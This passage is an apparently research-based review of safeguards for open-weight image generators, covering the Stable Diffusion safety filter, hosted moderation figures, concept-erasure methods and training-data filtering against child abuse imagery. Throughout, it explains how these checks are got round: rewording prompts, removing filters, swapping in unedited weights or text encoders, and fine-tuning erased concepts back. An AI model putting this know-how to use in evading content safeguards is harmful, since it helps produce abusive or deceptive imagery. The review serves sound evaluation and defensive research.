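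The filter passes each finished picture $x$ through CLIP's image encoder, which returns a vector $f(x)$. It then compares this with 17 stored vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$, each encoding a phrase for something the filter should block, and blacks out the picture if

$$\cos(f(x), c_i) > \tau_i \quad \text{for any } i$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and each concept has its own threshold $\tau_i$. Three more vectors represent "special care" concepts. If the picture is close to one of those, the filter lowers the 17 thresholds, so it blocks more readily.

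The developers published the vectors but not the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues encoded large numbers of candidate phrases with CLIP, which is public, and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, and the three special-care concepts were depictions of children. Nothing on the list concerned violence, gore or deception. The filter let through violent pictures, including violent pictures of children, and it was not designed to stop a fake photograph of a landmark on fire.

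The filter was unreliable even for sexual content. Modest rewording of prompts got sexual pictures past it. It also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none of Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz in the same scene. CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump close to one of the banned phrases.

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the filter's phrases to spare users explicit language. The researchers thought this was a valid reason but judged that secrecy did more harm than good. Someone building a website on Stable Diffusion could not know that the filter ignored violence, so they had no reason to add a second filter that covered it. Secrecy therefore did the most harm to operators who controlled the model while it ran and wanted to use that control well. It made little difference to home users, who could skip the filter without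 knowing what was in it.

The filter's design stayed in use longer than the model it came with. In a February 2025 revision of their paper, El Khader and colleagues still described the filter in Hugging Face's Diffusers library as the same comparison with 17 concepts. In a test on 400 generated pictures in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), the Stable Diffusion filter agreed with human judges on 59%, a newer research classifier on 73.5%, and a moderation service on 89.2%.

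### How well hosted checks perform now

A host can combine several checks, which together do far better than a typical single filter. Zhang and colleagues tested four filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, separately and together, using prompts for sexual, violent, disturbing, illegal, copyrighted and politically sensitive pictures. Without a filter, 79% of the prompts succeeded. The success rate was 66% and 51% with the two image classifiers, 17% with a text classifier, and 12% with a keyword list. With all four together, it was 8.9%.

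The two text filters had an advantage in this test because Zhang and colleagues wrote their keyword list for the same categories as their prompts, and had edited the prompts to make the risky content explicit. All the filters did worse when the researchers added attacks that disguise a request. Ordinary users' prompts are often much less explicit. In the set that Schramowski and colleagues collected, a language classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, although more than a third of the resulting pictures were inappropriate. A host that reads only prompts would have missed most of those pictures.

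Image classifiers have a different weakness. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares human labels for 1,500 pictures from five open models with the results of three moderation systems from OpenAI, Amazon (Rekognition) and Google (ShieldGemma). Each cell in the table gives precision, the share of flagged pictures that were harmful, followed by recall, the share of harmful pictures that the system flagged.

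| Content | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 98% / 30% | 65% / 71% | 10% / 20% |
| Violence | 93% / 69% | 94% / 63% | 59% / 37% |
| Self-harm | 93% / 15% | 18% / 65% | 9% / 59% |
| Hate speech | 4% / 4% | 100% / 7% | 22% / 56% |

OpenAI's system was nearly always right when it flagged a picture as sexual, but it missed 70% of sexual pictures. This is partly because the researchers counted even mildly sexual pictures as harmful, and partly because of the cut-off score. Given a random sexual picture and a random non-sexual one, the system scores the sexual one higher 92% of the time, so a host could catch many more by lowering the cut-off, though this would also cause more false alarms. The system has no category for hateful images, so the researchers used its highest score in any category. That score ranks a hateful image above a non-hateful one only 49% of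 the time, which is no better than chance, so changing the cut-off would not help.

These tests cover individual components, and the figures for a complete hosted service come from the company that runs it. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the main model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, 21.9% were blocked, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. A second model, Flare, let through 1.41%, and the previous version 1.64%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The main model did worst on violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, where it let through 2.86%. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since listed a card for a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

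With the main model's results, $r = 0.0109$ and $d = 0.219$, the formula gives a user whose account is suspended at the first block a 4.7% chance of getting a forbidden picture. If the suspension comes at the tenth block, the chance is 38%. Ten is only an illustration, because OpenAI's card does not give the number of blocks that leads to a suspension. The card's test prompts were also harder than ordinary traffic. Still, when a service lets through about one bad request in a hundred, its protection depends heavily on how it responds to the requests it catches.

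Stricter checks also block more legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of an earlier image generator on thousands of conversations that outside testers wrote to defeat its safeguards. With filters on prompts and pictures, 4.5% of results broke OpenAI's rules and the system refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, violations fell to 2.9% and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. Someone running an open model at home can avoid such refusals by switching the filter off, so even people with innocent purposes have a reason to do so.

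### Default filters as friction

A defender of bundled filters can reply that a filter left on by default can help even without control over the user, because most people are not determined attackers. Someone who gets a disturbing picture by accident has no wish to remove the filter, and someone who tries a harmful prompt on a whim may give up at the first blank image.

Schramowski and colleagues offer some support, since so many of their prompts produced inappropriate pictures without explicitly asking for them. But they collected those prompts by searching a public gallery for terms such as violence and nudity and taking the prompts behind the pictures that came up, so the 39% doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Giakoumoglou and colleagues provide a better guide. As a control, they generated 250 pictures from unaltered news captions, with the models' external filters switched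 off. Judges found sexual content in 0.8% of these pictures and violence in 0.4%. Users do get such pictures by accident, but so seldom that a default filter makes little difference to most of them. It could matter more for children, who were among Stable Diffusion's early users.

How much a filter reduces casual misuse depends on whether it covers the subject. One image classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested cut the success rate of prompts for explicit pornography from 98% to 17%, which would discourage many people who left it on. For scenes with weapons and fighting, it cut the rate only from 85% to 82%.

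Neither study measured how many people leave a default filter on, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. On Lexica, a public website that had just added image generation, Schramowski and colleagues tried prompts they knew the bundled filter would block and got the images, apparently without restriction. When a site's operator removes the filter, visitors don't have to disable it themselves. Zheng and colleagues cite a count of 40.6 million images posted on Civitai, in which the share flagged as unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The count is weak evidence of misuse, because much of this material is lawful adult content and people choose what to post, but it suggests that the site's users routinely generate images without a filter. Some publishers, including Qwen, don't supply a default filter.

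A bundled filter is cheap, and it is worth including for the people who never change a setting.

### Encrypted weights and protected hardware

The other reply is that a publisher could take back control by making the second premise true on the user's own machine. This would require both an encrypted model file and protected hardware, often called a trusted execution environment. Encryption alone is not enough because the program must decrypt the weights to run them, and someone with full control of an ordinary computer can copy them from its memory. A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read, and it can prove to an outsider which program it is running.

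The publisher would encrypt the weights and send the key only to hardware that had proved it was running the approved pipeline, including the filter. The user would enter a prompt and receive either an image or a refusal. This would restore the first two premises and stop the user from retraining the weights. The third premise would still require the machine to report detections, or at least to stop working after too many.

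There is little evidence on how this would work for image models. Zheng and colleagues reviewed the defences for open models in November 2026 and described two families: modules added outside the weights and edits to the weights. Neither family included encryption. The nearest existing product is Microsoft Paint's Cocreator, which has an online filter.

The hardware is also a weak point. The attacker owns the machine and can work on it undisturbed for months, and researchers have extracted secrets from earlier designs, including Intel's SGX. One successful extraction would permanently put an ordinary, unfiltered copy of the model into circulation, whereas a hosted service can repair a breach. Users also already have copies of Stable Diffusion and of much stronger models, so the scheme would protect only new models and withhold only the capabilities that existing ones lack.

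Even if it worked, it would not be open release in the usual sense. Anyone could download the file, but they could not read the weights, examine them for flaws, train an adapter without the publisher's permission or move the model to other software. Rando and colleagues' study of the Stable Diffusion filter depended on inspecting the code and the stored vectors. A sealed model would be closer to a hosted service running on the customer's hardware, and its publisher would keep run-time control for the same reason a host does.

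## Erasing a concept requires control over which weights are run

Filters fail on a home computer because the user can remove them. Editing the weights seems to avoid this problem, since there is no separate part to remove. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues made this argument for their method, Erased Stable Diffusion, in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). They wrote that it removes a concept from the parameters, "making it safe to distribute its weights", and that users could not circumvent it even with access to those weights.

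They were right that erasure needs no run-time control, because the edit is part of the file. But it restrains a user only under three conditions:

1. The user runs the edited copy.
2. The user leaves its parameters unchanged.
3. The user cannot substitute an unedited model of similar quality.

A publisher can't enforce any of these edits after release. Users can restore an erased concept by fine-tuning, or run another model that can already generate it. The effect of erasure therefore depends on how well the edit works when left intact and on which other models the user could run.

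### Training a model to steer away from a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion needs no pictures, only a short description $c$ of the unwanted concept, such as an artist's name. It uses two copies of the model, one with frozen parameters $\theta^*$ and one whose parameters $\theta$ will change. In each training step, the changing copy partly denoises a latent for the description. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that latent twice, once with the description and once with an empty prompt. The two estimates give a target:

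$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big]$$

The bracket is the direction towards the concept, and $\eta$ sets how far to go the other way. Training then reduces the squared error, which Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, write as

$$L_{\text{erase}} = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

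If $\eta = 1$ and the edited model learns its target perfectly, with its estimate for the empty prompt unchanged, classifier-free guidance gives $\epsilon_{\text{empty}} - s\,(\epsilon_{c} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$, where $\epsilon_c$ is the original model's estimate for the concept. This is the unedited model's formula with the sign of the guidance term reversed, so naming the artist now pushes the picture away from the artist's style as strongly as it used to pull the picture towards it. Safe Latent Diffusion makes a similar correction while the model runs, whereas this method builds it into the weights.

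The result depends on which layers the training changes. A version called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so it mostly affects pictures whose prompts name the concept. ESD-u changes the other layers and suppresses the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it. When they used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed traces of that style from pictures in other artists' styles.

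An edit trained on one description of a concept may fail on another that means the same thing. Kim, Min and Yang therefore search during training for small changes to the description's vector that bring the concept back, and train the model to suppress those too. For nudity, this lowered the success rate of the strongest attack they tested by 30 percentage points.

### Calculating new attention weights

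Other methods calculate the new parameters instead of training them. A cross-attention layer multiplies each of the prompt's vectors by two tables of numbers. One product, the key, helps determine how relevant the vector is to each part of the picture. The other, the value, is the information the layer mixes in. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) changes both tables so that the words for an unwanted concept produce the keys and values of something else.

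Let $W_0$ be one of the original tables, $c_i$ the vector of a concept to erase, $c_i^*$ its replacement, and $c_j$ a concept to keep. The new table $W$ minimizes

$$\sum_i \lVert W c_i - W_0 c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2$$

As *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains, the first term substitutes the new concept for the old one and the second preserves the concepts on the keep list. The third helps to preserve everything else and guarantees that the following solution exists:

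$$W = \Big(\sum_i W_0 c_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_j W_0 c_j c_j^\top + \lambda W_0\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^\top + \sum_j c_j c_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

A small case shows where the side effects come from. With a single concept $c$ to erase and nothing on the keep list, the new table treats any other word, with vector $d$, as follows:

$$W d = W_0 d + \frac{c \cdot d}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lambda}\; W_0 (c^* - c)$$

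If $d$ is the erased concept itself and $\lambda$ is small, the result is almost exactly $W_0 c^*$, as intended. If $d$ has nothing in common with $c$, then $c \cdot d$ is zero and the word is unaffected. Most words lie in between and shift in proportion to their overlap with the erased concept. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) notes that text vectors share a large common component, so an edit without a keep list also disturbs unrelated prompts.

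These side effects add up when a publisher erases several things. Deng and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. Unified Concept Editing removed all ten, but only because the edited model could no longer draw properly. On Flux 1.0, picture quality held up, but a classifier still recognized the erased objects in 77% of pictures, compared with 89% before the edit. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes the method as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that it may not work on a newer model even when it can be applied there.

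### Changing only the text encoder

The edit can also come earlier in the pipeline. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, leave the image generator untouched and retrain only the text encoder, so that it gives an unsafe prompt nearly the same vectors as a safe version of that prompt. They had a language model write 250 pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept. A second small network, the discriminator $D$, looks at each token's vector and estimates the probability that it came from an unsafe prompt. The encoder's loss is

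$$L = -\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\underset{t}{\text{avg}}\,\log\big(1 - D(h_t^{\text{unsafe}})\big) + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\underset{t}{\text{avg}}\,\big(1 - \cos(h_t^{\text{safe}},\, h_t^{\text{safe, original}})\big)$$

where $h_t$ is the vector for token $t$. The first part rewards the encoder for vectors from unsafe prompts that the discriminator takes for safe ones. The second keeps the vectors of safe prompts close to their original values. The discriminator and encoder take turns improving.

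Farashah and colleagues support this design with a bound. The chance that an unsafe prompt produces the concept is at most the chance that a safe prompt does, plus half of a measure of how well classifiers can tell the two sets of vectors apart. If no classifier can tell them apart, an unsafe prompt is no more likely than a safe one to produce the concept. The bound applies only to prompts drawn from the specified set, so it doesn't cover an attack prompt unlike any in that set.

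The training takes five seconds and does not slow down image generation. On three sets of attack prompts for sexual content, it lowered the attacks' average success rate from 93% to 1.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 43% to 7.5% on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. It reduced picture quality somewhat more than weaker methods did. Farashah and colleagues also erased ten celebrities from version 1.4. A detector recognized the erased celebrities in fewer than 1% of their pictures, and recognized 83% of the celebrities who should have remained, down from 90%.

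### Matching a safe prompt at every step

Some erasure methods train on partly denoised pictures from the original model. Once the edited model behaves differently, it produces intermediate pictures that the training never covered, and small errors can build up from step to step. OPSD-Erase (Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this by training on the edited model's own intermediate pictures.

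Take the harmless case of replacing cats with dogs. Let $c_1$ be a prompt for a cat, $c_2$ the same prompt with "dog" in place of "cat", and $c_3$ a prompt that has nothing to do with cats. Let $\mu(z_j, c)$ be the latent that one denoising step makes from latent $z_j$ under prompt $c$. Training repeats four operations:

1. Generate a picture from $c_1$ with the edited model and save the latent at every step.
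2. At each saved latent, compute the edited model's next step under $c_1$ and a frozen original's next step under $c_2$.
3. Do the same for $c_3$, but give both models the same prompt.
4. Adjust the edited model to reduce the differences.

The two parts of the loss are

$$L_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \theta(c_1)}\Big[\sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_\theta(z_j, c_1) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(z_j, c_2)\rVert^2\Big]$$

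$$L_{\text{preserve}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \theta(c_3)}\Big[\sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_\theta(z_j, c_3) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(z_j, c_3)\rVert^2\Big]$$

and the total is $L_{\text{erase}} + \lambda L_{\text{preserve}}$. In practice, Zheng and colleagues control the balance by changing how many prompts of each kind go into a training batch. Because the loss concerns only the result of a step, it works for both diffusion and flow-matching models.

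The table gives their results for sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first row uses real users' prompts collected by Schramowski and colleagues, and the second averages results over four sets of prompts optimized to defeat safeguards. FID measures how much a set of pictures differs statistically from a reference set (lower is better), and the CLIP score measures how well pictures match harmless prompts (higher is better). AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder against attack prompts, and TRCE is another fine-tuning method.

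| | Unedited | Erased Stable Diffusion | Unified Concept Editing | AdvUnlearn | TRCE | OPSD-Erase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, users' prompts | 34.7% | 31.2% | 8.2% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe, attack prompts | 69.9% | 67.3% | 27.0% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| FID | 27.2 | 26.9 | 27.2 | 29.7 | 26.9 | 27.2 |
| CLIP score | 31.0 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 28.9 | 30.7 | 30.8 |

On Z-Image, OPSD-Erase lowered the unsafe share from 10.6% to 1.1% for users' prompts and from 37% to 1% for attack prompts. The score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for, fell from 61.2 to 59.1. Erasing seven categories together, including violence and hate, was harder, with the unsafe share falling from 12.2% to 4.1% and GenEval falling to 55.2. A version of Erased Stable Diffusion adapted to Z-Image lowered the unsafe share to 1.3%, but its GenEval score was 14.5, so it probably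 drew little unsafe content because it ignored most of each prompt.

Zheng and colleagues also tested ordinary objects, which may be harder to erase because they are common in training data. They removed ten from Z-Image at once, replacing bananas with apples, umbrellas with swords and so on. An automated judge found none of the ten in the test pictures, and the GenEval score stayed at 60.1. In the cat-to-dog test, reworded prompts, half of them in Chinese, produced a cat in only 0.5% of pictures.

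It is less clear whether the choice of intermediate pictures explains these results. Zheng and colleagues found that, of the edited models they measured, OPSD-Erase strayed least from the safe step during generation. But they did not make this measurement for Erased Stable Diffusion, which also trains on latents from the model being edited but did badly in their table. The explicit safe target and the harmless prompts may matter just as much. The tests also cover only written prompts, although many pipelines also accept pictures.

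In the security game, a persistent user draws at random from the users' prompts. To have a 95% chance of getting an unsafe picture, they need to generate 8 pictures with the unedited Stable Diffusion, compared with 554 with the OPSD-Erase version. At ten seconds a picture, the time needed rises from a minute and a half to an hour and a half.

### Why published results disagree

A method can do well in one paper and badly in another. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 under the same conditions. They generated 8,015 pictures per method from 5,637 prompts and counted how many fewer showed nudity, violence or horror than with the original model. They then repeated the test with attack prompts, using separate edits for each theme. The table shows the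 reduction in unsafe pictures for seven of the methods.

| Method | Where it acts | Ordinary prompts | Attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | While the model runs | 92% | 96% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 71% | 94% |
| SalUn | Denoising network | 64% | 56% |
| MACE | Denoising network | 34% | 85% |
| Unified Concept Editing | Cross-attention | 26% | 46% |
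| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 8% | 15% |
| ESD-u | Other layers | 5% | 24% |

Users can switch off the most effective method, so Chen and colleagues consider methods of this kind unsuitable for open-source release. Among edits saved in the model file, AdvUnlearn did best. MACE resisted attacks well but made the model's images worse, with an FID of 51 compared with 18 for ESD-u (lower is better). On one set of crude prompts from the forum 4chan, both versions of Erased Stable Diffusion produced slightly more unsafe images than the original model.

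Erased Stable Diffusion did much better elsewhere. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, which took some of its figures from earlier work, the method cut unsafe pictures across seven categories by two thirds. In Chen and colleagues' test, which used prompts from the same collection, it cut them by no more than 10%. Chen and colleagues gave every text-based method the same list of 14 keywords covering all three themes, and they attribute the poor results to settings that need adjusting for each concept. The two studies also used different detectors. A publisher who chooses a method by its headline figure could therefore find that it removes far fewer unsafe pictures than expected.

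How well erasure works also depends on the base model. Zheng and colleagues report that AdvUnlearn let through about 3% of attack prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Deng and colleagues applied it to SDXL, three kinds of attack succeeded between 66% and 79% of the time. Most methods were developed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, so their best figures are weak evidence of how well they work on the models people download now.

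### Whether the knowledge is gone

An edited model that never draws a cat may have lost the ability to draw one, or only the connection between the word "cat" and that ability. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) calls the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. This matters for open weights because a user may find it easier to restore an ability that is still in the weights than to train it from scratch.

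Edits to the text encoder don't change the image generator's weights, so the generator keeps all its original abilities. Edits to cross-attention also leave most of the model unchanged. According to Deng and colleagues, the key and value matrices hold 2.2% of the denoising network's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3% in SDXL.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues examined edited models using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates the many numbers active inside a model into a short list of features, which often correspond to recognizable things. They gave the original and edited models pairs of prompts that described the same scene with, say, a cat or a dog, and compared the resulting features. This identified features that responded to the cat in the original model but had weakened after erasure. They then strengthened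 a few dozen of these features while the edited model ran, without changing its weights or the prompt, and checked whether the cat reappeared. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

The study applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, making 78 combinations. Eleven had too few usable cases, often because the edited model still drew the concept without any help. The concept returned in 40 of the remaining 67, meaning that a detector found it significantly more often than with random features, and by at least 20 percentage points.

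| Kind of concept | Combinations tested | Concept returned |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

The erasure method also made a difference. Concepts returned in nine of 13 cases after Unified Concept Editing and eight of 13 after ESD-x, both of which edit cross-attention, but in only five of 13 after ESD-u.

The figure of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and counted a concept as recovered if either worked on the same test scenes. Separately, the two methods succeeded in 22 and 37 cases. They call this part of the study exploratory. In a fresh test with everything fixed beforehand, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, against none of 48 with random features. The difference is real but below their own 20-point threshold. On a version of FLUX.1,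 with a breed of dog as the concept, the count was 11 of 48 against 8 of 48. Some of the "recovered" pictures had cat fur but no cat. Three people judged a sample and found a recognizable cat in the prompted scene in 10 of 20 pictures, against 1 of 20 in the control.

The audit also doesn't establish how much information about the concept the edited model retained. The strengthened features take their values from the original model, so the audit may supply some of the information it appears to find. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the same intervention could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. They do demonstrate that the edited model can still use such information when it is supplied. The audit requires a copy of the original model, and anyone who has one can already use it to generate the concept.

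### Editing for the audit

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues described an audit that bypasses the prompt. The original model draws the concept, the auditors partly cover the picture with noise, and the edited model finishes it with an empty prompt. A classifier then outputs a confidence, from 0 to 1, that the result shows the concept. For the ten objects erased from SDXL with six earlier methods, including two designed to resist attack prompts, this confidence ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

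Their own method, AVCE, edits both kinds of attention layer. For cross-attention, it uses a formula like that of Unified Concept Editing, but first searches for other vectors that would bring the concept back and weakens the layer's response to those too. Self-attention layers, which relate the parts of the picture to one another, receive no text. AVCE records the activity that accompanies the concept in these layers, summarizes it in a matrix $\Sigma$, and shrinks the weights along those directions:

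$$W_{\text{new}} = W\,(I + \kappa\,\Sigma)^{-1}$$

If the concept's strength along some direction is 4 and $\kappa = 1$, the layer's response in that direction falls to a fifth of its original value. Its response in directions unrelated to the concept doesn't change. A round of fine-tuning follows, because these calculations treat each layer separately.

AVCE lowered the audit's confidence to 0.18 on SDXL. With ordinary prompts, it reduced the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the ten erased objects from 87% to 8%. The best earlier method that left the model usable reduced it only to 64%. Attacks that succeeded 68% to 80% of the time against the strongest competing method succeeded 15% to 17% of the time against AVCE. Image quality, measured by FID, worsened from 11.9 to 14.9, about as much as with the other methods. On Flux 1.0, recognition fell from 89% to 16%. Erasing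 one concept from SDXL took 15 minutes, and erasing 20 took 17 minutes.

These are large gains on models on which most earlier methods had failed, and they support the idea that an edit should reach beyond the layers where text enters. The audit scores are weaker evidence than the attack results. AVCE uses signals from auditing in its training, which gave it an advantage on that test. The half-covered picture also still contains traces of the concept, which even a model that had never learned the concept might partly restore. Deng and colleagues compare AVCE only with other edited models, so the score of a model that had never learned the concept is unknown. They did not test whether fine-tuning brings the erased concepts back.

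### Unedited copies

Even a perfect edit would not stop a user from running the original weights. The models that Zheng, Deng, Farashah and their colleagues edited were already public, and the unedited versions remain available. Wu and colleagues raised this objection to erasure in 2023.

An attacker who replaces the edited model with an unedited one spends most of the time downloading it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is about 5.5 GB, which takes a little over seven minutes to download on a 100-megabit connection, and version 1.4 is a similar size. The unedited model then needs a minute and a half to produce an unsafe picture, so the total is about nine minutes, compared with an hour and a half of prompting the OPSD-Erase version. Once downloading an unedited model is faster than prompting the edited one, strengthening the edit no longer increases the time an attacker needs.

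Users can also undo the erasure by replacing one component. If the publisher has edited only the text encoder, putting the original encoder back restores the original model, because nothing else has changed. Farashah and colleagues present the frozen generator as an advantage, since it makes the method quick and easy to move between models, but it also makes the protection easy to remove.

Withdrawing the old version would not help much, because other people have copies and can repost them, as the user ybelkada did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. None of these erasure papers measures how many people run unedited copies, so the share of users an edit would reach is unknown.

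The substitute can also be another publisher's model. Black Forest Labs reported that its models had less than a tenth of the vulnerabilities of other popular open-weight models, which implies that more vulnerable models were easy to find. A publisher's edit can therefore lose its value when a competitor releases a more vulnerable model.

### Where erasure still helps

Most people don't want to get around an edit, and for them the first two conditions usually hold by default. Someone who installs a program that comes with the edited model will run that model. Erasure has an advantage here over a bundled filter, because a website or program can drop the filter with a small change to the code, but the model will still be edited. In Zheng and colleagues' test, which used no filter, editing the model reduced the rate at which a set of users' prompts produced unsafe pictures from about one in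 three to about one in 200.

Companies that build services on an open model gain more from erasing a concept. They choose the weights and keep them on their own machines, so their customers can't substitute another copy. They can also combine the edit with auditing. If a host detects half of all attempts and closes an account at the first detection, an edit that cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from 2% to 0.2% lowers a user's chance of ever succeeding from 4% to 0.4%. Editing the weights also adds no computation per picture, whereas GLoCE, which attaches extra modules to the model, increases generation time by about 20%, according to Farashah and colleagues.

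The case for erasure is strongest when a developer edits a new model before anyone outside has the weights. Users then can't download the original, so they must retrain the edited model or use another one. How much this hinders them depends on the image they want. A model from 2022 can produce a crude image of a landmark on fire, but a fake news photograph that stands up to close inspection may need the newest model available. The edit withholds only what the new model does better than the unedited alternatives, and that advantage shrinks whenever someone releases a comparable model without the edit.

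## Whether a removed concept stays removed after retraining

A user can try to restore a removed concept by training the model further. This should be hardest when the developer filtered the concept out of the original training data. If the developer instead erased cats from a trained model, the model may still be able to draw them and have lost only the link to the word "cat", which a little training could repair. If the developer removed every picture of a cat before training, the model never learned to draw one, and the user has to teach it.

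The child-safety organization Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend, among other measures, keeping pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow these recommendations. Creţu and colleagues were the first to test whether such filtering keeps a model from producing child sexual abuse material.

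### Why deleting the forbidden pictures is not enough

Suppose a developer deletes every photograph of the Eiffel Tower on fire from the training data. The model still trains on photographs of the tower and on photographs of burning buildings. Both appear in many settings and with many captions, so the model learns what "Eiffel Tower" adds to a picture and, separately, what "on fire" adds. A prompt with both phrases can then produce a scene that was never in the training data. Developers want models to be able to combine concepts this way, because it also lets a model draw an astronaut riding a horse.

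A filter therefore has to remove at least one of the parts. The developer chooses a set of concepts to remove, $C'$, and trains on $D \setminus D_{C'}$, where $D$ is the training set and $D_{C'}$ is the set of pictures in it that show any of those concepts. To prevent child sexual abuse material, the developer could put children, sexual content or both in $C'$. Creţu and colleagues chose children, because a filter needs a definition and "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define. Their definition of a child covers any depiction of someone under 18, including drawings, sculptures and pictures that show only part of a body.

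Removing all pictures of people from the training data would be safer. The developers of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, did this for one version and could not get it to draw a person, but few users would want such a model. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out only pictures that scored high on an automated measure of sexual content, and other researchers still got sexually explicit images from the model.

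### Finding the pictures to remove

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. Some estimate age from faces, some ask a vision model about the picture, and others check the caption with a keyword list or a language model. On a hand-labelled sample of 10,000 pictures of people, the best combination found 93.9% of those with children. It also flagged 35% of those without children, and these false positives made up almost two thirds of all the pictures it flagged.

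The most accurate detector would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and \$23,400 to run on a second collection, so the researchers used a cheaper one that found 87.3% of the pictures of children. They estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller collection after filtering, and 519,000 in the larger. The same detectors would miss millions of pictures of children in a commercial training set of billions.

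### A harmless stand-in

Making child sexual abuse material for research would be unethical and illegal, so Creţu and colleagues measured how easily a model could draw a child wearing glasses. Glasses, like nudity, change how recognizable a person is and can affect whether they look like a child. The filtered training data contained few children but plenty of adults in glasses, so the model would have to combine the concepts of a child and glasses.

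The researchers trained models from scratch, with and without the filter, on each of two public collections, CC3M (2.3 million captioned web pictures) and LAION-Face (34 million pictures that contain faces). They kept everything else the same, including the starting weights and the order of the pictures. They then recruited 1,135 people online, who each saw 12 pictures and rated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each showed a child wearing glasses. A rating of at least "slightly confident" counted as a success.

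Filtering made success only slightly less likely. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a user needed 12 pictures from the filtered CC3M model, a success rate of a little under one in four per picture, and 9 from the filtered LAION-Face model. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a news article from the German research centre CISPA, puts the extra effort at up to about ten prompts. Users needed fewer tries with the model trained on more data, which suggests that the same filter would be even less effective on a commercial model.

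The filter had a larger effect on age. Raters judged the children from filtered models to be at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, and the average judged age rose from between seven and eight to about 15. In the count of 12 pictures, a child of any age is a success, so the filter would look stronger if the security game also specified an age.

### What fine-tuning restored

Fine-tuning removed most of the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. The fine-tuned CC3M model needed only one more picture than the unfiltered one, and the fine-tuned LAION-Face model needed no more. The age gap shrank to 2.6 years on CC3M and 3.3 on LAION-Face. When the researchers personalized models to particular people, five internal raters found no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered versions.

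To test whether a better detector would help, Creţu and colleagues also simulated a perfect one. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains *gatito*, Spanish for "small cat", which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the name's letters scrambled and got 85 of 100.

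This result is unsurprising, since people fine-tune models to add subjects the models don't know. Users can add a filtered-out concept the same way, by supplying the pictures that the developer withheld. Filtering therefore hinders users most when such pictures are hard to get. Sprigatito was also a fairly easy case, because Stable Diffusion's training data already included many cats and cartoons. A concept unlike anything in the training data might take longer to add.

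### Harm to innocent pictures

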